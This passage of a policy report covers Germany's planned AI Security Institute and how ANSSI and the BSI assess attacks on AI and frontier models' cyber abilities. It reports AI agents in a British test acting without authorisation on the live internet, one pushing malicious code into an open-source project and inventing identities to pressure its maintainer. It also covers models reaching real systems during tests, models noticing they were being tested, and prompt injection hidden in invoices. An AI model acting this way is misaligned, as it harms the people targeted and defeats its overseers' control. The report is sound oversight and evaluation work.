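The government also has not decided which models the institute should test. It could follow the AI Act and test only general-purpose models with systemic risk. Pralle and colleagues think this is too narrow for a body concerned with national security, because a specialised model can be just as dangerous. They give the example of a genome language model, which learns from genetic sequences and could help someone design a pathogen. They also want the definition to cover both models that anyone can download and models that companies keep to themselves, and not to depend on today's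 technology. But they admit that a very broad definition could overextend the institute. A short list that the institute revises every few months would probably work better than a statutory definition.

The uncertainty about DE-AISI's mandate may already do some harm. A developer considering lending it an unreleased model has to guess whether the institute will remain a scientific body or later take on regulatory tasks. Only the government can settle this, and until it does, companies have a defensible reason to wait.

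The legal form is undecided too. Pralle and colleagues favour a limited company owned by the federal government, mainly because it could pay and hire more freely than an authority. In its June position paper, *AI Security Institute* (2026), Bitkom asks for a statute that would also eventually make access to classified information possible. Bitkom wanted the digital ministry clearly in charge, with the Chancellery and the interior and defence ministries involved, so that the institute could decide quickly. The government instead gave the lead to two ministries. The interior ministry could hardly be left out, since the BSI supplies half of the core, but a disagreement between the two ministries would have to go to the Chancellery or wait.

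Wählisch is more concerned with what happens after a test, and fears technically impressive research that changes nothing. If DE-AISI finds a serious threat, somebody has to decide whether to involve the BSI, BNetzA or the AI Office, which of them can demand a correction, and when to inform the public. So far the government has not published a procedure for these decisions. The problem is smaller in the first phase than he suggests, because BSI staff who discover an urgent weakness can tell their own agency at once. It will grow when the institute moves out of the BSI and has its own staff and confidential information.

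He also wants the institute to have strict rules for its own experiments. The British institute showed why in July 2026, when AI agents it was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several identities to put pressure on its maintainer. The team had deliberately given the agents internet access but had not actively monitored them. It discovered and disclosed the incident itself, and set out to change its practices. A similar accident in Germany would raise the question of who was in charge, because the virtual institute runs its tests inside one of two agencies that answer to different ministries.

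### The contest over the site

Several parts of the country wanted to host the institute. Bavaria campaigned for Munich and the Saarland for Saarbrücken, while individual members of the Bundestag argued for Dresden and Darmstadt. Bonn's advantage was that the BSI has its headquarters there.

The Saarland tried hardest to host the institute. Saarbrücken has a university, DFKI, CISPA, two Max Planck Institutes and branch offices of both the BSI and BNetzA, which is a lot of relevant expertise for a fairly small city. The state's premier, Anke Rehlinger, offered financial help, possibly including the institute's rent for a time. The opposition CDU group in the state parliament, from the Chancellor's party, also backed the bid, and several research institutions wrote a letter supporting it.

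On 28 August a Politico newsletter reported that the government had chosen Berlin for the institute, according to *Bundesregierung siedelt KI-Sicherheitsinstitut in Berlin an* (2026), and the ministries confirmed it three days later. The digital ministry, the interior ministry and the Chancellery all took part in the choice and reportedly wanted the institute close to the government's work. The choice covers only the first phase. The Saarland's economy minister said he would have preferred a single decision on the merits for the whole institute, and his state would try again in the second phase.

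Pralle and colleagues would keep the institute in Berlin because they expect it to spend much of its time briefing several ministries at once, sometimes at short notice and with classified material. They note that the foreign intelligence service moved its headquarters from Pullach, near Munich, to Berlin for similar reasons. Berlin also has a large AI industry, and recruiting may be easier there. The arguments against Berlin are Germany's habit of spreading federal institutions across the country and the Saarland's wish to become a technology region.

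The case for Berlin is strong if DE-AISI mainly advises ministers, but weaker if it mainly tests models. Testers need computers and colleagues more than nearby ministries, and potential colleagues already work in Saarbrücken. The government would find the choice easier if it first decided how much testing the institute will do itself. The location matters less in the first phase because the BSI still has its headquarters in Bonn.

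### The first months

The Bundestag news report *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026), published on 27 October, summarised the government's latest answer to members' questions. Nearly five months after the council's decision and eight weeks after the launch, the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or finances. It repeated that it would build the institute up step by step.

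In August, the ministries did not say how many posts or how much money they intended for DE-AISI, and they initially did not answer a journalist's question about it. mobiFlip's account of the October answers mentions up to 250 million euros for a framework contract on secure AI platform services, but lists this separately from the institute's expansion.

The draft budget for 2027 gives little information about the institute's costs. *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*, a November article on the news site netzpolitik.org, found that only three of the more than 80 items in the digital ministry's section of the main budget clearly concern AI. The ministry announced 80 million euros for AI applications in public administration and business, but did not answer the site's question about how its AI spending breaks down. Even a clearer budget for the digital ministry might show only part of the institute's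 costs, because the BSI belongs to the interior ministry.

As for the quick tests that Wildberger promised in June, the BSI had yet to run one on Mythos.

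## How the agencies test whether AI systems can be attacked

ANSSI and the BSI know attacks on AI systems better than any other part of AI evaluation. The BSI's *AI security concerns in a nutshell* (2023) introduced developers to the subject, and a month later the agency released a longer paper on generative AI. Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2024) revised that paper and gathered its countermeasures against the risks of language models into one chapter, because several address more than one risk. The revision appeared in April 2024, the same month ANSSI published its own security recommendations for generative AI.

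Since then, the agencies have gone from describing attacks to telling auditors what to check. But they leave most of the testing to others, which limits how much they learn from it.

### What counts as an attack

ANSSI's *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle* defines the cybersecurity of an AI system as the study of its weaknesses and their remedies, with the aim of protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability against an attacker. This means an attacker should not be able to read secrets, change what the system does or put it out of action. The definition would be much the same for other software, but an AI system has at least one component containing a model that has learned from data. Testers therefore also have to examine the training, since tampering with the training data compromises the model that later goes into service.

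The definition requires an attacker. If a chatbot invents a court ruling, ANSSI regards this as a safety problem and does not examine it. It makes an exception for errors that let an attacker in. Suppose an AI assistant writes firewall rules from requests in everyday language and makes one rule too lax. Nobody has attacked the assistant, but an intruder can now enter the network, so ANSSI would examine the case for that risk.

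Testers have to decide what access and knowledge the attacker has. ANSSI lists the possibilities. The attacker may reach the system only through a programming interface or may control the hardware. He may know the model's general architecture or every detail of it, and he may be able to read or change some of the training data. A chatbot that withstands attacks from someone who can only type questions may quickly fail against someone who has a copy of the model, so a test report that leaves out the attacker's access is of little use to a buyer.

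### The main kinds of attack

ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l’IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), a risk analysis prepared for the Paris AI summit, distinguishes three families of attack on AI: poisoning, evasion and extraction. ANSSI's press release *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) gives an example of each.

In a poisoning attack, someone alters the training data or the model itself so that the system responds wrongly to every input or only to a particular one. ANSSI gives the example of a secure warehouse whose video surveillance has been trained to treat anyone wearing a certain colour as harmless, so a burglar wearing that colour would not set off the alarm. ANSSI thinks such an attack would be very complex and need a lot of preparation. It would also be hard to find by testing, because the surveillance would work normally until somebody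 wore that colour.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a model without changing the model. A fraudster might adjust the details of a bank transfer until the bank's AI no longer classifies it as suspicious. Testers can imitate this fairly easily by altering transfers and counting how many the AI no longer flags.

Prompt injection also works through the input, using hidden instructions. The BSI treats it as a form of evasion. ANSSI discusses it under the connections between an AI system and other systems, because a hijacked assistant can do more damage when it has access to more data and commands. Giving the assistant only the connections it needs limits the damage even when no filter catches the attack. For example, an assistant that can read invoices but cannot make payments cannot pay a fraudster, even if an invoice contains hidden instructions to do so.

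Extraction means getting confidential information out of the system. A spy might recover a vaccine formula from a drug company's AI, or steal the model itself by copying its parameters.

In February 2025, ANSSI considered all these attacks less likely in the near future than ordinary ones, such as taking over an administrator's account or exploiting a flaw in a software library. That is a useful warning to companies that worry about exotic attacks and neglect password security. But assistants that read emails and act on them give attackers a much easier way in than poisoned training data. By November, the BSI had a guide to evasion attacks on language models. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* reports the BSI's warning that even the top providers were struggling to defend against evasion attacks.

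The BSI's guide to countering evasion attacks on LLMs is for developers and for IT managers in companies and public authorities, according to *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025). It recommends technical filters, careful prompt design and organisational precautions. The BSI compiled the guide from public sources and sees its main value in the systematic approach, according to *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (Deutscher Präventionstag, 2026). The guide can help a company choose its defences, but it is not evidence that the BSI has measured how well they work.

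### A risk analysis and a crisis exercise

Five French public bodies, including AMIAD, worked on ANSSI's risk analysis, and 19 foreign partners signed the English version. These partners include the BSI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from Canada, India, South Korea and Singapore. The document advises organisations to analyse the risks before deploying an AI system, find out where its models and data come from, and require human approval where the risks justify it. It also recommends that governments develop security evaluations and certification capacity based on common standards, and that cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes agree on who is responsible for what.

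The signatories accepted no obligations, so the long list of names is weak evidence that they will do any of this. It is more useful that ANSSI and the BSI now describe the main risks in similar terms. They have also jointly written recommendations on AI programming assistants. They will need a shared view of the risks if they ever want to recognise each other's AI tests.

On 11 February 2025, ANSSI held a crisis exercise with Campus Cyber, a French cybersecurity hub. According to ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), more than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part, and another 50 people facilitated or observed. The participants worked through two scenarios in which an attacker had compromised an AI supply chain, meaning the models, data and software that a company obtains from others. ANSSI organised the exercise because it thought AI and cybersecurity experts did not work together enough.

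The exercise tested how people and organisations respond to an attack, so it gives no figures on how well any model resists one. Its most useful result may be the participants' explanation of why AI models are hard to repair. When a company learns of a flaw in ordinary software, it usually waits for the manufacturer's patch and installs it. ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* records two reasons why this often fails with AI. An update can disrupt a customer's fine-tuning (additional training for its own purposes), and the exact word or phrase that triggers the fault is hard to identify. The participants suggested stronger filters around the model, a temporary replacement or small adjustments to its weights.

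They also recommended penetration testing models both by hand and with automated tools, and testing the security of a limited version of each system before full deployment. But they noted that there were no standard security criteria for AI models. Without these, two testers can look for different things in the same model and both report finding nothing wrong.

### The BSI's criteria catalogues

The BSI has been trying to fill this gap for years, first with AIC4, a catalogue for AI services in the cloud that extends C5, its general catalogue for cloud security. The BSI issued a new version of C5 in April 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *BSI C3A*, but it has decided not to update AIC4 while work on international test criteria continues.

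The BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* acknowledges the limits of AIC4. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly when its inputs change or someone manipulates them, and the BSI considers it an open question how far this can be audited. AIC4 therefore requires providers to analyse what could go wrong, take precautions and disclose the remaining limits. An auditor can check that they have done so. This shows the customer that the provider looked for weaknesses, though a better attacker might still find more.

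The BSI's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) suggests methods and tools for technical and document-based tests. The consultancy d-fine, in an article with the same title, counts almost 100 criteria in ten areas, on subjects such as security, fairness, data quality and governance. Each criterion comes with requirements, suitable test methods and references to existing rules. The BSI's project developed the criteria from real uses of AI in the financial sector.

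A bank that uses AI to detect fraud could apply such a catalogue in two steps. In the document-based test, an auditor would check that the bank's risk analysis covers customers who try to fool the model. In the technical test, the auditor would slightly change the amounts or descriptions of transfers that the model had correctly flagged and count how many now passed as normal. The technical test is much more informative, but it takes longer and someone has to decide how many missed frauds are acceptable.

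usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025) reports that the BSI has also published a catalogue for generative AI in the federal administration. The BSI has also published a draft on the quality of training data, which contains 143 metrics and methods, according to heise online's *Data quality*. With its Italian counterpart, the BSI led work by the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies on a list of ingredients for AI systems. IT-Administrator's *G7 fordert mehr Einblick in KI-Systeme* explains that the list should cover models, data sets, infrastructure and security measures, among other things. If a popular data set turned out to be poisoned, a hospital with such a list could check whether its software had used it.

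The BSI's criteria in these catalogues are broader than ANSSI's definition of cybersecurity, which excludes a model's ordinary errors. The BSI asks auditors to consider performance, data quality and, in finance, fairness. This suits a bank that wants to know whether it can rely on a system as a whole, but an auditor with 100 items to check may spend too little time trying to attack the system.

In July 2026 the BSI published a draft of A5, short for AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture. A summary by the security consultancy usd, *A5* (2026), describes it as a standard framework for assessing whether AI systems are trustworthy, intended for providers, operators and others responsible for developing or overseeing them. The BSI has begun with a baseline module of criteria that apply to any technology and use, and it accepted comments until 31 August.

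A5 follows the C5 approach and uses ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of matters other than financial accounts. If A5 works like AIC4, the company will supply evidence about its AI system and the precautions it takes. An independent auditor, whom the BSI does not choose, will then check that evidence against the BSI's criteria. The customer will use the auditor's detailed report to decide whether the system is secure enough for the intended use. The BSI issues no certificate for AIC4.

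German industry will probably welcome the choice of standard. In June, Bitkom (2026) complained that a different draft, on how companies prove they comply with Germany's IT security law, hardly referred to recognised audit standards. Bitkom named ISAE 3000 as a relevant one.

The arrangement is much less useful for building the state's own knowledge. The BSI does not receive or evaluate AIC4 reports. If the same rule applied to A5, auditors could examine hundreds of AI systems and find the same weakness in half of them without the BSI knowing. The agency could avoid this by requiring auditors to send it their main technical findings, without the companies' names if necessary. This would create more work for the BSI, but it would give DE-AISI evidence that no single auditor has.

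### Certifying a product that keeps changing

ANSSI has a much bigger role in product certification, which it wants to extend to AI through its SEPIA project. Licensed private laboratories do the testing, but ANSSI checks their work and issues the certificate.

The procedure works well for smart cards, which change little for years after they are made, but an AI service may change every few weeks. The provider can replace the model, rewrite its standing instructions, adjust the filters or connect it to new tools, and any of these changes can make the service easier or harder to attack. If a laboratory needs two months for its tests and the provider updates the model every six weeks, the certificate will cover a version that the provider has already replaced.

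Repairs cause the same difficulty. If the laboratory finds that a hidden instruction can make an assistant forward private emails, and the provider retrains the model to stop this, the provider will sell a different model from the one the laboratory tested. The laboratory then has to repeat at least some of its tests, because the new training may have weakened the model somewhere else.

*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) argues that one-off document audits cannot keep up with AI agents, whose behaviour varies from one run to the next, and proposes continuous checks instead. This seems right for services that change often, but continuous checks need continuous access and funding, and the laboratories' customers currently pay for one examination at a time.

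Laboratories can still use much of the old procedure. The servers, user accounts and software libraries around a model change in more familiar ways, and ANSSI thought in 2025 that attackers were most likely to target these. A laboratory can also certify a product whose model stays fixed, such as a number plate reader, much as it would other equipment. For services that change constantly, it could approve a set of tests that the provider must repeat after every update, and check periodically that the provider does so. It would have to keep some of the tests secret.

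Some German certifiers examine particular uses of AI. The TÜV organisations, private bodies best known in Germany for inspecting cars, will start regularly operating a joint AI certification programme in 2027, according to manage it's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. The pilots involve the police of Baden-Württemberg and an AI assistant for care advice, among others. Certifying a particular use is more practical than certifying a general-purpose model as secure for every use, because the certifier knows which data the system can access and what it is allowed to do. The TÜV organisations also want independent tests of frontier AI, as manage it's *Frontier-KI* reported on 3 November 2026. They would have a commercial interest in providing these tests, but they make a good point about not relying on manufacturers.

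In a 2025 white paper, the BSI warned that explanations of a model's decisions calculated after the fact have weaknesses that limit their use in assessments. Auditors would save time if they could read a model's reasons instead of repeatedly testing its behaviour. The BSI has long treated auditing as a research problem and runs yearly workshops on it with the TÜV association and a Fraunhofer institute.

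The Cyberagentur, a federal agency that commissions cybersecurity research, works on the same problem through its RSML programme. In a contribution to a Bitkom paper, it stresses that AI systems create new weaknesses throughout their life, from manipulated training data to attacks during operation. A single test just before release will miss some of these. Research can improve the test methods, but laboratories still need rules for deciding whether a system passes.

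### What a success rate means

Such rules would have to specify what share of attacks a system may let through, and a figure that sounds low can be far too high. Suppose a filter against hidden instructions lets through 1 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That is about 10 percent for 10 attempts, 63 percent for 100, and more than 99.9 percent for 1,000.

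An attacker can send 1,000 emails at almost no cost. To keep the chance that any of them gets through below 1 percent, the filter could miss only about one attempt in 100,000. A laboratory would have to run several hundred thousand attempts to show this with any confidence, and repeat the test after the next update.

Independence here means that every attempt has the same 1 percent chance of success, whatever happened before, which is rarely true of real attempts. A filter might stop every attack on nine goals out of ten and let through 10 percent of the attacks on the tenth. It would let through 1 percent on average, but 1,000 attempts per goal would achieve only the tenth goal, while the formula would predict success on practically all of them.

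Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview support the same conclusion. At the single-attempt success rate of 0.43 percent for computer use, 200 independent attempts per goal would have succeeded at least once on about 58 percent of the goals. The actual figure was only 21.43 percent, even though the testing tool refined its attacks between attempts, so some goals were evidently much harder to achieve than others. A company would want to know which goals the attacks achieved, because sending out the customer database is far more harmful than changing a calendar entry.

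The formula can also make a system look safer than it is. Attackers learn from failed attempts, and once one of them finds a text that works, others can use it against every company with the same filter. However, the operator may notice the failures and block the attacker long before he reaches 1,000 attempts. Blocking helps against someone who types into a chat window, but much less against someone who plants instructions on thousands of web pages and waits for an assistant to read them.

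A good test report would give the results for each of the attacker's goals and state how many attempts were made, what access the attacker had, and whether they could adapt their method. ANSSI and the BSI are well qualified to demand this, because security testers have long had to think about persistent attackers.

### Secure systems that can harm others

An AI system that passed all these tests could still be dangerous to other people, because the tests don't cover harm to them. Suppose a customer asks a model to find a way into a hospital's network, and it does. The AI system would still be secure under ANSSI's definition, because nobody has read its confidential data, changed how it works or disabled it.

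If the developer has trained the model to refuse such requests, a security test can measure how hard it is to get around the refusal, but measuring how much the customer gains by doing so requires a capability evaluation. A filter that lets through one attempt in 100 may be good enough for a model that writes clumsy phishing emails, but a single success may be too many if the model can take over a company's network. The people who tested the filter cannot tell from that test which kind of model is behind it.

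## How the abilities of frontier models are measured, and what the agencies have done so far

Before measuring how a model could be used against others, evaluators define a threat model, which describes who might use the AI and for what. For The Last Ones, its simulated company network, the British AI Security Institute assumed an attacker who already has access to a small company's network and wants to take it over. A model that fails this test could still help a fraudster who only needs convincing emails, so the result applies only to the threat being tested.

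### From a threat to a judgement

The testers then build a task based on the threat. In The Last Ones, the model has to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this involves exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing passwords, moving from one machine to the next and taking programs apart to see how they work. The task has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, so a model that completes only part of it still receives some credit.

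A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to a program that passes its commands to a computer, returns the output and lets the model reason before the next command. If the model is given poor tools, the tests can make it look harmless when it is dangerous. In the original tests, the program was simple and had access to Kali Linux, an operating system made for penetration testing.

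Testers also have to decide when to stop an attempt. They set the limit in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and The Last Ones allows up to 100 million per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, so its score is a minimum. A wealthy attacker could pay for more tokens.

A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the testers repeat the task and score each attempt. Scoring is fairly easy in The Last Ones, because the model either reaches a milestone or does not. It is much harder when someone has to judge whether an answer was harmful.

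A model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the task is for people. The institute's figure of 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate. For a separate set of shorter tasks, it timed human experts on more than a third and used experts' estimates for the rest. It uses these times to calculate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in expert working time, that the model completes with a given probability. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes for an 80 percent success rate. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

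The tasks then proved too easy for this method. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, with a fortieth of the tokens allowed in The Last Ones. The institute therefore knows that the model's horizon is long but not how long. A French or German evaluator starting now would have to build harder tasks to measure the best models.

Finally, the testers judge what the score means outside the test. The AI Security Institute advises organisations to install updates, restrict access and keep logs. It is also building test networks with active defenders, because undefended ones no longer distinguish between the strongest models. The British result concerns small, weakly defended networks. National cybersecurity agencies such as ANSSI and the BSI have an advantage at this stage because they are well placed to estimate how many hospitals and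 town halls have such networks.

### What ten attempts can show

Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones in April 2026, and the newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 in May. Ten attempts each are too few to show that the model became twice as good in a month.

The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true success rate. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of attempts and *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its limits are

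[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The range is about 11 to 60 percent for 3 of 10 and about 31 to 83 percent for 6 of 10. Two ranges can overlap even when the difference is real, so it is better to compare the results directly. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, a gap of three or more would still occur about 37 percent of the time.

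The institute would need about 42 attempts with each version, using up to 8.4 billion tokens in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Using the number of steps completed as well as the final result gives more information from each attempt, so it takes fewer tokens. Other tests help too, such as the industrial network, which only the newer version finished. The model probably did improve, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

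The difference between a 30 and a 60 percent success rate matters less to a defender than it seems, because an attacker can try more than once. If attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in five tries is 83 percent at the lower rate and 99 percent at the higher.

Failures are more misleading. A model that succeeds 26 percent of the time would still fail all ten attempts in about one of every 20 ten-attempt tests. A minister should therefore not be very reassured if an agency reports that a model "could not" take over a network after ten attempts.

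### France in the joint tests

France's public record in this kind of work comes mostly from the joint tests of the international network of institutes, founded in November 2024. The network has ten members, including France and the European Union but not Germany (UK AISI, 2026). It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain now coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

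The first joint test was a pilot in November 2024, before INESIA existed. Institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the report names no other institute.

The network presented the second test in Paris on 11 and 12 February 2025, less than two weeks after the French government announced INESIA. France contributed its own benchmark of 13,000 cybersecurity prompts. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a British team ran each prompt ten times on Mistral Large, which produced 130,000 answers. Mistral, a French company, had published the model's weights, so access was not the obstacle.

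The network's summary gives no score for the French benchmark. The members were more interested in method, and found that they saved time by agreeing on the prompts in advance and using Inspect, Britain's open-source testing software. France showed that it could write a large set of questions, but it did not show that it could run them or that the answers would predict a real attack.

The other part of the test, which also measured refusals rather than abilities, compared models' answers across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two models on more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to talk a model out of its rules. French staff assessed the answers in French. The models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though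 within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. The published figures come from one run per language, and most languages had few human reviewers.

France did more in the third test, in July 2025, which dealt with AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and one on cybersecurity, led by Britain. In the first strand, two models attempted 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks asked directly for help with a crime. Others were harmless but contained a hidden malicious instruction, or left out information the agent needed to act safely. Human reviewers judged that one model behaved acceptably in about 46 percent of cases on average and the other in about 23 percent.

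The institutes also used two other models as automatic judges and compared their verdicts with those of the human reviewers. The models disagreed with the reviewers in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the model and the language. The models were usually more lenient, so an evaluator who relied on them alone could overstate how safe a tested model is.

The French team tried to improve the judging model's instructions. The original version asked the model to identify the type of task before deciding whether the agent had behaved well. The team removed that step because the testers already knew the task type. It added a question about whether the agent's tools had failed during the task, then tried the new instructions in a complete run on a model it hosted itself.

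France's extra question helps to distinguish an agent that refuses to commit a fraud from one that tries but fails to operate the software correctly. This matters for measuring danger, because the agent that refuses is safer than one whose next version may succeed. The run was only a proof of concept, and the report credits it to "France AISI" as a whole, so it is not evidence that ANSSI's own specialists took part.

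### The cybersecurity strand

Despite ANSSI's role in INESIA, France worked on fraud and data leaks rather than in the cybersecurity strand. Seah and colleagues name Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office as the institutes that ran the cybersecurity tests, with Canada, Kenya and South Korea helping to analyse them. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the AI Office's part. The AI Office was therefore running cyber evaluations in 2025, although it supposedly needs technical help from the national agencies. But the tests used open models and existing benchmarks, so they do not show that the AI Office can evaluate a new frontier model.

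The three institutes gave two models 40 difficult capture-the-flag tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 others from Intercode, with ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time. Changing the benchmark affected the success rate far more than rewording the instructions or removing individual tools.

One model used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81 percent of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the allowance hardly helped, because the model was spending its tokens unproductively. The newer models in The Last Ones, however, keep improving as their allowance rises to 100 million tokens. A tester in 2026 who relied on the 2025 lesson that more tokens hardly help would have stopped much too early and underestimated these models. Evaluators therefore need regular practice on current models, which neither INESIA nor the BSI can get from reading other institutes' reports.

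Seah and colleagues also found that ten attempts per task gave hardly more certainty than five. The joint test averaged its results over dozens of tasks, so a few more attempts at each added little. Ten attempts may still be too few for The Last Ones, because it is a single task and repeating it is the main way to find out how reliably a model completes it.

### Who runs the models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares the roles of all ten members in the three tests. It distinguishes between deciding what to test and controlling the models and computers needed to test it. An institute that can do only the first depends on others to run its tests. In every test, the institutes that led also ran the models.

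France helped design two tests, ran models in one and led none. It moved from supplying questions to running its own version of a test within half a year, which is real progress for an institute with no staff of its own. Adan and colleagues caution that a report may leave out some of the participants' work, so France may have done more than the record shows.

No German body took part in any of the three. LawAI, a legal research institute, infers from Germany's joint statements with Britain and France that DE-AISI is meant to join the network. According to the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, Germany and Britain have also agreed to exchange methods and staff knowledge, including on what advanced models mean for cybersecurity.

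The network then published guidance on automated testing, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026, but Adan and colleagues found no fourth joint test by October. Members can also work in pairs. For *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Singapore and South Korea combined their scenarios and software to test whether agents leak sensitive data during 12 routine office tasks. France and Germany could now run a similar test on a model with public weights. They would not need a developer's permission, and BSI staff would get the practice they missed in the network's tests.

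### HEGEMON

Germany has a programme for measuring AI models in security work, but neither the BSI nor DE-AISI runs it. The Cyberagentur has hired four teams for HEGEMON, a three-year competition. The research centre DFKI leads one team, and the others come from a Fraunhofer institute, the company dida Datenschmiede and the Institute for Applied Computer Science. The teams adapt existing foundation models, mostly from the United States or China, to work with maps and other geographical data.

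Cyberagentur's *Europe’s path to a more transparent application of foundation models* describes the tasks, which require models to summarise information about a country, turn satellite and aerial data into map outlines, and answer questions about a map, such as where its medical facilities are. The teams submit their work to a separate platform that runs every model under the same conditions. The main tests take place after nine, 20 and 36 months.

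The best feature of the competition is that each team also writes a benchmark. Cyberagentur's *Foundation models in the security context under the microscope* (2024) explains that every model will be tested on every team's benchmark. If a team wrote a benchmark to suit its own model, it would quickly become clear that the model scored well only on that benchmark.

Experts from the BSI, the armed forces and ZITiS, which develops technology for Germany's security authorities, helped to assess the proposals before the Cyberagentur chose the teams. The Cyberagentur's head of AI, Daniel Gille, praised their judgement as grounded in practice. This work gives the BSI some experience of what makes a good benchmark, but not of running tests.

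HEGEMON also measures how useful models are rather than how dangerous they are. Its results should show a German officer whether a model can find a hospital on a map, but they will not show whether the same model can break into the hospital's network.

### ANSSI's opinion on cryptography

ANSSI came closer to judging a dangerous ability on 4 December 2026, when it published an opinion on recent advances made with AI and their effect on cryptography. Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. Governments are now moving to "post-quantum" methods, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers as well. Several of the main post-quantum standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

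Three days earlier, Anthropic had released four papers on lattice-based cryptography. They include a new attack on the structured lattices behind three American standards. It would need more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer (ANSSI puts the number of electrons in the universe at about 2^256). The best known attacks need far fewer, so the new one does not threaten the standards in practice. ANSSI nevertheless considers the approach new and thinks others might build on it. The remaining papers strengthen confidence in FrodoKEM, a standard that uses lattices without such structure.

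ANSSI quickly gave organisations useful advice. It told them to keep moving to post-quantum methods, combine these with established ones and make sure they can replace an algorithm that turns out to be weak. It wants all sensitive systems converted by the end of 2030.

ANSSI relied on the published papers and on a review by a group of outside cryptographers who had seen them about two weeks in advance. The agency largely agreed with the group's technical conclusions and described no experiment of its own. It assessed what an AI-assisted result means for encryption and did not evaluate how capable the AI is.

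To evaluate the model's capabilities, ANSSI would have to find out whether the model can produce such results repeatedly, how many attempts it needs and how much help it gets from experts. The agency could give the model deliberately weakened encryption methods whose flaws only the agency knows, and count how many the model breaks. ANSSI is well suited to run such a test because it already advises on cryptography.

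No national body in France or Germany appears to have published a capability evaluation of a frontier model. The closest is France's 2025 run on its self-hosted model, which tested instructions for the judge more than the model. ANSSI or the BSI may have confidential results, which their governments could still act on. But other experts cannot check unpublished results, and such results do little to convince a developer that the agency is a capable tester.

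### Keeping a test contained

Testing a model's offensive skills can do damage. The testers weaken the model's safeguards, give it attack tools and often tell it to break in. Wählisch notes that these conditions reveal abilities that ordinary tests would miss, but also make it easier for a test to affect real systems. In 2026, models reached real systems outside the test environment during tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute.

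The safest precaution is to simulate everything. The third joint test used imitation tools, so an agent could "transfer" money without moving any. This made the test less realistic. Agents failed because an imitation of the software platform GitHub could not process ordinary search commands. They also sometimes detected that the situation was artificial, and Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in English. A model may behave differently when it detects that it is in a test and that its actions have no real consequences.

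A copy of a company network on virtual machines is a better compromise, provided the machines have no route to the internet. The testers can cut them off completely only if they have the model's weights on their own computers. Otherwise the model runs on the developer's servers, and its commands have to reach the test network from outside. The testers can place the program that communicates with the developer outside the test network and let only commands and results through. Someone then has to watch that channel and be able to close it at once.

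Much of this is familiar to a cybersecurity agency. Its specialists know how to examine malicious software on isolated machines, separate networks and look for signs of intrusion. They are likely to treat the model as an intruder from the start, which a machine-learning researcher may not do. On technical grounds, ANSSI and the BSI should be better at building the enclosure than a new institute without their experience.

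The agencies' advantage is unproven, though, and having security experts close by does not guarantee safe testing. The British institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, yet its team did not monitor agents that had internet access. An agent may also act for hours on many machines and change its plan, so testers have to track what it is trying to do as well as which files it accesses. Wählisch recommends continuous monitoring, strict limits on outside access and an independent review of serious incidents.

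That last recommendation is awkward for a security agency. If an agent escaped from a test at the BSI and attacked a German company, the company would normally ask the BSI for help, and the BSI would be investigating its own mistake. An attack on a foreign company could be worse. If the company traced the intrusion to ANSSI's computers, it would have reason to suspect the French state, and France would have to persuade the company's government that a defensive agency had lost control of an experiment.

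## How evaluators get access to the models

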